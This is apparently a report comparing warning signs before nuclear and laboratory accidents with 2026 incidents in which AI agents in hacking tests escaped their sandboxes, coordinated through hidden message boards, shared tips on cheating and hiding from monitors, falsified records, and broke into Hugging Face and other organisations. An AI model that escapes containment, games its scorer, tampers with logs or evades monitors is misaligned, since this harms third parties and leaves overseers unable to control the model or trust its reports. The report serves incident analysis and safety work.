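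Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the service. The next day responders discovered the takeover, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They rebuilt the service without the weaknesses they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by exploiting a different weakness. They searched for material related to their test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

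| Date | Sign | Who saw it at the time | What followed | Lead time to 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | an agent wrote a stray file to the shared service | apparently nobody | nothing | 82 days |
| 12 May | an agent left the first message for other agents | apparently nobody | nothing | 60 days |
| about 26 May | agents exchanged messages and went online | an internal team | the leaders of incident response did not learn of it | about 46 days |
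| 27 June | agents moved through the research network | on-call staff | the test continued | 14 days |
| 5 July | agents had taken over the shared service | incident responders | repairs, then a restart | 6 days |

Investigators found the file from 20 April by searching old logs, and it would probably have meant little to anyone at the time, so the team's discovery in late May is a fairer starting point. That was about six weeks before the agents got out on 8 July, and slightly longer before they broke into Hugging Face. The June alert came two weeks before the break-in.

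Even the shortest of these lead times was long enough to stop the test. OpenAI blocked all ExploitGym runs on 20 July, the same day it understood what the agents had been doing.

### Why the test continued

The people who led OpenAI's incident response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although another team had seen it in May. OpenAI did not explain in its August reports why the information had not reached them. Warnings had also stalled between departments at Babcock & Wilcox before Three Mile Island, but the engineers there had written memos asking for a specific change. OpenAI has not said whether the team in May asked anyone to act.

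The decision on 27 June to let the test run is harder to understand, because the staff on call had found the message board themselves. OpenAI has not published their reasons. ExploitGym asks models to attack software, so the staff may have mistaken signs of hacking for the test working as intended. We also do not know how many similar alerts they handled that month. If there were hundreds and all the others were harmless, letting the test run may have been routine. Still, they knew that agents meant to be isolated were communicating, so the isolation had failed whatever the agents were saying.

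In July the responders did act, but repaired only the shared service. The repairs had some effect, since three attempts to reach outside sites failed on 6 July. But the agents still depended on a service connected to the internet, the test still included tasks that no model had ever solved, and the same research model went back to work on them. According to OpenAI's report, this model had been training while the first message board existed. Rebuilding the service erased the messages but could not erase anything the model had learned from using them. Mayak's managers had also made only a partial fix in 1957, when they retrained the operators but kept the equipment.

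The company also misjudged what kind of problem it had. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it at first understood even the break-in at Hugging Face mainly as a security issue. It concluded only later that the cause was misalignment, meaning that the models were pursuing their tasks in ways their developers did not want. A security team that finds an intruder fixes the vulnerability the intruder used, but someone who studied the models' behaviour might have asked why so many agents were looking for vulnerabilities and whether they would find another.

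OpenAI already had software that reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works and flags dangerous plans. It used these monitors on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on the tests in which the incident happened. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had refined its monitoring methods using what it learned from the incident. Staff had already had much more than a day's notice without those monitors.

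OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a summary published the same day, the company wrote that those signals should have triggered one.

OpenAI did act on a warning from another long-running research model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on 20 July, describes failures that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI had paused access to the model, added tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. In one case, IT Brief reports, the model was told to post its results only on an internal chat system, but it spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions and then posted them on a public site. Earlier models had given up when they hit the restrictions. OpenAI thought the experience confirmed the value of iterative deployment, and it is a fair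 example of the policy working. But OpenAI's own staff had been using the model on a small scale, which may have made its failures easier to notice than those of tens of thousands of running agents.

*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes another sign, this one outside the company. For about two months, OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by agents, which shared advice on cheating and on hiding their behaviour from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to the company, which suggests that somebody there had found out. OpenAI confirmed the episode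 in September, after Reuters reported it, but did not say when it had learned of it.

### What the models may have learned in training

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. After the incident, the company searched millions of training and testing records for behaviour like that seen in July. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them, especially when the tools they were supposed to use were missing or broken.

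Some agents received rewards for it. One agent, told to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, got hold of the original, copied it and received a high score. Agents also found unofficial ways to communicate. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same during the run, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the communication began because it had trained its models to work together on other tasks.

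These findings support OpenAI's conclusion that training may have reinforced the behaviour. But a rising rate during one run cannot show how the model would have behaved if the company had caught the behaviour and withheld the rewards. If OpenAI is right, failing to notice the early cases also made later ones more likely. Nuclear accidents differ in this respect, because uranium that has become critical once is no more likely to do so again.

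The test made things worse by including tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These were 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board in July. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to find the board.

### The independent investigation

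At OpenAI's invitation, three outside researchers spent six days at the company examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board in July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

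The attack was pointless even by the agents' own standards. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks without solving them. But they concluded from the published description of ExploitGym that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they would have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

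The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but more than 90% of those active on the board at the time took part. One agent that refused wrote "clearly unethical. We won't", according to OpenAI's summary.

At least 20% of the agents whose records the investigators studied showed an interest in tampering with those records, and about 7% of the records contained falsified entries. All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the scorer rather than people. But the researchers could not rule out subtler changes, and investigators depend on such records to find out what happened.

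Chance may have helped to limit the attack. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, many agents stopped running at once, including those coordinating the others. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process probably ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI had still not noticed the break-in when Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI finally traced the agents after a 19 July alert about their activity inside OpenAI's own network.

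OpenAI decided what the investigators would examine. Virtually all of their data came from 7 July or later, and the signs in May and the company's response were outside their remit. The investigators could not question the research model, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the enormous number of records, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on AI companies for access and want to stay on good terms with them. We can therefore learn a good deal from the investigation about how the agents behaved, but nothing about why staff let the test go on, for which the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account.

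### The harm and its limits

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained passwords and other credentials, some private data and four private collections of source code. They also altered one of Hugging Face's code collections, but nothing they wrote went into a release. Outside Hugging Face, they took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used people's accounts on other services.

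On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets. This happened more than two and a half hours after the alert that led to their discovery. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products, and no one was hurt. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things".

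The setting also limits what the incident implies about products already in use. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround the models its customers use, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but companies will keep switching off safeguards to find out what their newest models can do, and those are the models they understand least.

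OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It meets this report's definition of the term, but not the EA Forum's, which requires a global catastrophe.

### The public signs

People outside OpenAI had already seen AI models take part in serious hacking. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, lists several cases from the previous nine months. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude models to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. Between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and election authorities, and stole hundreds of millions of records. AI did about three-quarters of the work. In a related attack on a Mexican water utility, Claude picked out the systems that run the physical plant as a target, though the attackers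 had not set out to reach them.

The closest precedent came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model had escaped its test environment, reached the internet and posted on public web pages without instructions to do so. Anthropic disclosed this deep in a 244-page document.

According to the essay, little about the July incident was new, and people noticed it partly because it made a good story and partly because the AI companies stressed its importance. The Mexican case supports this view. It did far more measurable damage, but Anthropic never gave it a dedicated report, and the details came from less well-known security firms. Similarly, OpenAI's agents were already evading human moderators on the German wiki in June, but almost nobody heard about it until September.

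The campaign of November 2025 is a problem for the argument, however, because it shows that attention to an incident can fade even when a company emphasizes it. Anthropic gave the campaign a prominent report and newspapers put it on their front pages, but by the essay's own account the urgency was gone within a month. Congress held one hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing.

The July incident also differed in substance from the earlier ones. People had chosen the targets in the Chinese and Mexican campaigns, but nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Mythos Preview had acted without instructions too, but in the episode the essay describes, it posted on web pages rather than breaking into another company. In July, hundreds of agents cooperated in the attack. They used previously unknown weaknesses, an ability that the essay acknowledges in a footnote was new.

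Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the incident the first publicly known case of an autonomous system of AI agents designing and successfully carrying out such an attack. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as autonomous, because on 1 July the security firm Sysdig had already described a ransomware operation as the first documented attacker to be automated from start to finish.

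OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" in its first announcement (OpenAI, 2026). The description suited the company, because people are less likely to blame it for failing to foresee something new. Some security specialists told reporters that agents had left their test environments before, and were surprised that AI companies had lacked the controls to detect it, according to Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026). Others blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments, as Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reports. Both accounts can be accurate, because agents had escaped tests before but not in an attack on this scale.

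The incident probably also drew attention because it had a named victim. Hugging Face made the break-in public before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible, so the episode could not remain a paragraph in a long technical document. Politicians also had an American company to hold responsible, unlike in earlier cases where the attackers were Chinese spies or unidentified criminals. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Altman for a briefing, and fifteen state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records.

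At least one closer warning had stayed private. The security company Xbow uses AI agents to look for weaknesses in its clients' systems, with their permission. Around December 2025, Xbow's staff forgot to switch on the safeguards during a laboratory test, and an agent broke into a system and stole credentials, according to *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026). Xbow disclosed this on 22 July 2026, the day after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic found similar incidents in its own records only after OpenAI's news prompted it to look.

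## What developers and governments did after July 2026

Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were taking hacking tests from an outside company, Irregular. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected.

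The search missed a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Anthropic found nothing else as serious, though it relied on Claude to judge what other copies of Claude had done.

The January incident came more than five months before the attack on Hugging Face. If Anthropic had noticed it and told other developers, they would have known that a model in a hacking test might attack a real company, but not about the weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment, because Claude didn't need to break out of anything.

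Two more developers soon made similar admissions. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026). Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026). At Anthropic, at least, OpenAI's warning arrived quickly, but the accidents it might have prevented had already happened. Any developer that has not searched its records could have had similar incidents without knowing.

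### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. Claude kept calling the internet a simulation in its written reasoning, so the company concluded that Claude had attacked real targets by mistake. By 9 September it thought Claude's reasoning had been biased towards believing the internet was a simulation, and that the models had been reckless. It admitted that it should not have relied on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

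The new diagnosis rests partly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original records, sometimes after changing the evidence they were shown. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. In reruns with clearer signs that its surroundings were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, a research model had stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. It continued in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

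OpenAI had also started by treating its incident mainly as a security problem. Such a problem would be easier to fix, because a company can correct a faulty setup much faster than it can change how a model behaves. Anthropic still thinks none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. But in a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, its newer models took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. One of Anthropic's new monitors would also have missed the original incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

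Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended its riskier training tasks for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It asked testing partners to check before every test that the environment is sealed, to tell models what they may not touch, and to confirm that each task can be solved. Confirming that tasks can be solved addresses a cause of the July attack as well as Anthropic's own failures, because OpenAI's agents had concentrated on tasks that no model had ever solved.

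Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations based partly on the Hugging Face incident, that model was willing to break out and attack other systems. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. The company thanked OpenAI for publishing the details that the simulations drew on. Fortune (2026) had reported on 24 July that AI executives wanted more information and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. A day later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The report came out a month later.

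METR also agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, on better terms than OpenAI had offered for its own. The agreement runs for at least eight weeks, compared with six days at OpenAI. It covers records from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

### OpenAI slows down

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers until it had built safer arrangements. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that smaller training runs and tests continued while the largest planned runs stayed on hold.

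OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI uses that label for a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal. Its safety framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI might have slowed down in August even without the July incident. It is hard to say how much of the delay was a response to that warning.

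The delay gave OpenAI time to add safeguards, and by November it had released models from the Astra family. The UK AI Security Institute tested two of these models with the safeguards off and reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that the results supported the "Critical" rating.

OpenAI now requires software to monitor every test and reinforcement-learning run in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

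OpenAI also began to publish smaller incidents, disclosing six on 16 September, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). The earliest was from October 2025. In that month and again in January 2026, models put data on public file-sharing sites without asking the user. The first of these incidents came more than eight months before the attack on Hugging Face. They were much milder than the attack, but they also involved models sending things outside OpenAI without permission.

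### The September recurrence

On 20 September a research model in training got onto the internet. It was supposed to answer questions using a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

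Detection was much faster than in July, when OpenAI took more than a week to find out what its agents were doing, but the response was still slow. In August the company had told staff to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false. If that rule applied to this alert, nobody followed it for about two hours.

OpenAI had written a safety case for the run, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the run was safe enough. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the case assumed the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. The officials who licensed the plant at Tokaimura had also ruled out the accident that later happened there, but they had not required an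 alarm in case they were wrong. OpenAI's safety case was better than that licence in this respect, because it included monitoring for the failure it had ruled out.

OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It abandoned the model involved and planned to train a new one from scratch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. Its September statement indicates that the pause began some time after it stopped the run.

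### Which failures the new measures address

In October, OpenAI announced that its most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The November document adds a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and has OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers around its research. It also requires safety cases and two reviews, one before a model moves from research to use by staff and one before release. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically (日本時事新聞, 2026, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*).

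Together with the changes that OpenAI made in August, these measures address most of the failures that the company has described:

| What went wrong | When | OpenAI's remedy | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leaders of incident response did not learn what another team had seen | late May | Rules on when to escalate, who must respond and who can approve a restart | August |
| On-call staff let the test continue | 27 June | Pause after a severe alert unless staff can show within 30 minutes that it is false | August |
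| Agents found another way online after repairs | 8 July | Stronger isolation and continual testing; later, no live internet in frontier training | August to November |
| No software monitored the agents' reasoning | July | Monitoring of all tests and reinforcement learning with tools for the most capable models | August |
| The automatic shutdown did not work | 20 September | A central halt within 35 seconds | November |

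Of these remedies, the 30-minute rule would probably have helped most in July. On 27 June the staff had already confirmed that the alert was genuine, so the rule would have required them to stop the test. A 35-second halt would have made no difference that day because nobody wanted to use it.

The staged reviews would also have done little. The research model behind most of the attack never left the research stage, so it would not have reached a review for wider use. A safety case written before the test restarted on 7 July might have helped, if writing it had forced someone to explain why the agents would not look for another way out. But OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power.

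### Intrusions that came to light later

The review after the Hugging Face incident also found an earlier intrusion in Australia. On 18 June, 23 days before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a public website for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on reports in the Guardian and elsewhere, the model reached four government systems in all. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Another 'Rogue' Agent Incident* (2026) reports that it obtained non-public files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model saw any patient's records.

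OpenAI discovered the intrusion in mid-August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, when it emailed a public inbox. Staff read the email on 11 September, told Australia's cyber security agency on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays inside the government. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach. A government task force is investigating. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the intrusion and its handling of it.

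OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used other developers' access keys to get data from the US Census Bureau, and had reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission. TechSpot found no sign that the agents took confidential federal records. The research group Transluce reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried and failed to break into an Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed that report, and the department found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases.

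OpenAI's new disclosure procedure may not prevent another delay like the one in Australia. The company promises to disclose straightforward incidents within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases that involve other organisations follow a slower track, so the deadlines are loosest for the incidents most likely to have harmed someone outside OpenAI.

### Three dismissals

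The procedure also lets any employee report a suspected incident, and appeal to senior leaders if others decide against publishing it. Three weeks after announcing the procedure, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

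The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. The Associated Press (October 2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak was told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

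It is unclear from these accounts who is right. OpenAI has good reason to control some information, because records of its incidents may describe weaknesses in other companies' systems. But METR is one of the few outside checks on what the company says about the July incident. Even if the dismissals were justified, employees who believe the three lost their jobs for speaking too freely will be more careful about what they report. Hiding a problem from management can be deadly, as it was at Mayak in 1968, when a supervisor died after trying to fix one before management found out.

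### What the law required

In August, members of Congress and state attorneys general sent letters to OpenAI, and a Senate investigation followed. Neither the letters nor the investigation created any rule for other developers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already required developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. Such incidents include any loss of control that kills or injures someone, and harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds for casualties and damage and allows 72 hours for reporting, but it does not take effect until January 2027.

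Nobody was hurt in July, so OpenAI's disclosure was in practice voluntary. One clause of SB 53 covers models that deceive their developer to get around controls, even if nobody is harmed, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A lawyer might argue that this clause applied, but as far as investigators could tell, OpenAI's agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer rather than the company.

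OpenAI (2026) used a similar scale in a framework it published in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework defines a systemic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

Such thresholds are reasonable for defining a catastrophe but far too high for collecting warnings. None of the 22 criticality accidents in process plants would have met them. Three Mile Island would have met them because of its cost, but the stuck valve at Davis-Besse would not. By contrast, Canada requires laboratories to report exposures whether or not anyone falls ill, and the American nuclear regulator scores near misses at power reactors.

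The EU's AI Act has a lower bar for reporting incidents than California's law. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents, and a single death can be enough to make an incident serious. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). Bloomberg reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to Reuters (December 2026).

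Those investigations may fail because the Act exempts research. According to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026), some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests in which the models escaped. If they are right, the strongest law available does not apply to testing, the stage at which most of the known break-ins happened.

### What governments and companies have promised

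International efforts have produced only promises so far. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026). The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google and Meta, which had confirmed break-ins by their own models.

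Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, Al Jazeera, November 2026). He cannot compel governments to agree to one.

In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to set binding safety and security requirements for developers, and cited the Hugging Face incident as a reason. A month earlier, OpenAI had promised to work with other developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support. Until governments act, OpenAI can relax its monitoring, its 30-minute rule or its ban on internet access in training if they become too expensive, and no law requires its competitors to adopt these safeguards.

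## What the cases have in common and where they differ

AI developers adopted their new safeguards only months ago, and nobody knows how long they will last. Most of the older cases are over, so we can compare them on the five tests. In each of the first 14 cases below, a worse event followed. In each of the last six, nothing worse of the same kind has so far followed the warning among the people it most concerned.

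A remedy that left the main danger in place counts as "no" on the fourth test. In the fifth test, "others" means another organisation or country. The entries for criticality accidents are based on the catalogue by McLaughlin and colleagues.

| Case | Smaller event first? | Survivable? | Recognised? | Acted on in time? | Reached others? | Lead time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos experiment, 1946 | yes | yes | yes | no | unclear | 9 months | a death with the same core; the ban on working alone |
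| Mayak, January 1958 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 8 months | a death in 1957, kept secret; the measurements that followed |
| Los Alamos plant, December 1958 | yes | yes | unclear | no | unclear | 6 months | the Y-12 accident; a review that planned safer vessels |
| Influenza, 1977 | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear | no laboratory has admitted a role |
| Birmingham smallpox, 1978 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | 5 years | the London outbreak of 1973; the Cox report; letters between Bedson and WHO |
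| Idaho, 1978 | no | – | – | – | – | 4 years | an analysis from 1974, but no earlier accident with this cause on record |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 18 months | the stuck valve at Davis-Besse; the memos by Kelly and Dunn |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear | complaints about filters, made public long afterwards |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | yes | yes | yes | no | partly | 10 years | the Leningrad accident; the measurements of 1983; the Shteynberg inquiry |
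| Novosibirsk, 1997 | yes | yes | no | no | unclear | about 1 year | a uranium deposit found in 1996; no search of the connected tanks |
| Sarov, 1997 | yes | yes | yes | no | unclear | 34 years | two men injured there in 1963; the rule requiring a supervisor |
| Tokaimura, 1999 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 35 years | published accounts of Wood River; a licence that ruled out an accident |
| SARS in Beijing, 2004 | yes | yes | yes | no | unclear | about 7 months | infections in Singapore and Taipei; WHO's guidance of December 2003 |
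| Hugging Face, July 2026 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | about 46 days | OpenAI's technical report |
| Mouth pipetting, since 1915 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no worse event | Kisskalt's count; warnings still in print 80 years later |
| Los Alamos experiments, since 1946 | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | no worse event | remote control from 1947; seven later deaths abroad |
| Smallpox laboratories, since 1978 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no worse event | WHO's count of laboratories holding the virus |
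| American reactors, since 1979 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no worse event | new training and instructions; no matching Soviet changes before 1986 |
| American laboratory incidents, 2014 | yes | yes | yes | unclear | no | no worse event | the funding pause; live anthrax sent from Utah until 2015 |
| AI developers, since July 2026 | yes | yes | yes | unclear | yes | no worse event | new monitoring at OpenAI; Anthropic's search of its records |

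A smaller event came first in 11 of the 14 cases that ended in a worse one. None is on record at Idaho, and outsiders don't know enough about the 1977 influenza or Sverdlovsk to tell whether there was one. The share is therefore between 79% and 93%, depending on those two cases. After each of the 11 smaller events, people were still alive and had the means to investigate it. Somebody recognised at least nine of them as warnings, but nobody acted in time on any of the 11.

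The choice of cases guarantees that last figure, however damning it looks, because a disaster that people prevented could not appear among the first 14. The last six rows can't show how often precursors occur, because each of them starts from a warning.

Hindsight and the choice of well-documented cases probably make the share of cases with a precursor too high as well. Catherine Tinsley, who studies how organisations respond to near misses, writes that many and perhaps most man-made disasters follow near misses. But a manager can't use her judgement or the 11 cases to estimate how likely an accident is to lead to something worse, because both leave out accidents that led to nothing worse.

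A few entries are judgement calls. Staff at Novosibirsk removed the deposit they found, so one could argue that they recognised the danger, but they acted as if it were confined to one vessel. A warning also need not be an accident. Analysts at Idaho had described much of the fault on paper, and people at Pirbright knew about the damaged drains long before foot-and-mouth disease escaped.

### Where the warnings failed

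In nine of the 11 cases, somebody had recognised the danger before the failure. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from disasters including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the hospital patients killed in the 1980s by the Therac-25 radiation machine. It says the hazards were "well-known beforehand but not acted upon", and blames conditions such as constant rush, weak internal controls and cultures in which nobody wants to hear bad news. The paper's argument has the same weakness as the table, because both start from disasters and a warning that nobody recognised leaves no memo for investigators to find.

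The people who saw the danger often could not stop the work themselves. This was true of the engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, WHO's smallpox inspectors and the physicists who measured the flaw in Chernobyl's control rods. It may have been true of the OpenAI team that found the agents' message board in May. At Los Alamos in 1945 and Mayak in 1957, the people in charge knew of the dangers but chose remedies that left the main one in place.

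Lack of time explains few of the failures. The 12 known lead times range from about 46 days to 35 years, with a median of a little over a year. Los Alamos, the Soviet authorities and OpenAI all announced or took important steps within days or weeks after the worse event, and had more than enough time to do so beforehand. The two longest lead times deserve less weight, because few people who remember an accident are still working 35 years later.

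### How far the lessons travelled

Lessons spread most reliably within a single site, though sometimes only after a second accident. Los Alamos moved its experimenters away from the core only after two deaths. Mayak continued to have accidents after it began replacing its vessels. Even within OpenAI, what one team saw in May did not reach the people leading the response in July.

Sites in the same country did worse at learning from each other's accidents. Advice from the London smallpox outbreak reached Birmingham, where the university accepted part of it and then let the policy lapse. Babcock & Wilcox had not told its customers what its engineers had learned from Davis-Besse. *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record* reports that at least 13 serious power-reactor accidents came before Chernobyl, and that the authorities hid them even from the industry's own managers and operators.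 The IAEA lists the lack of feedback from operating experience and poor communication between designers, operators and regulators among the critical factors in the Chernobyl accident.

Secrecy cannot explain every case in which one country failed to learn from another's accidents. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* (1971) gave the same cause, "hand stacking reflector", for the deaths of Daghlian and Slotin. Readers could see that the laboratory had repeated an accident, yet later accidents in Argentina and Russia killed people who were in the same room as their assemblies. Published accounts of Wood River did not prevent the accident at Tokaimura either. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) makes the related point that collecting AI incident reports does not in itself lead anyone to learn from them.

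### What marked the successes

Only the smallpox laboratories passed all five tests. The Los Alamos experimenters and the American reactor operators passed the first four. Process plants partly succeeded, cutting their accidents from about one a year in each of two countries to about one a decade worldwide.

In all of these cases the early accidents did limited harm, so people had more than one chance to correct their mistakes, and process plant operators used a great many. But limited early accidents did not ensure success, since they also came before Chernobyl and Tokaimura.

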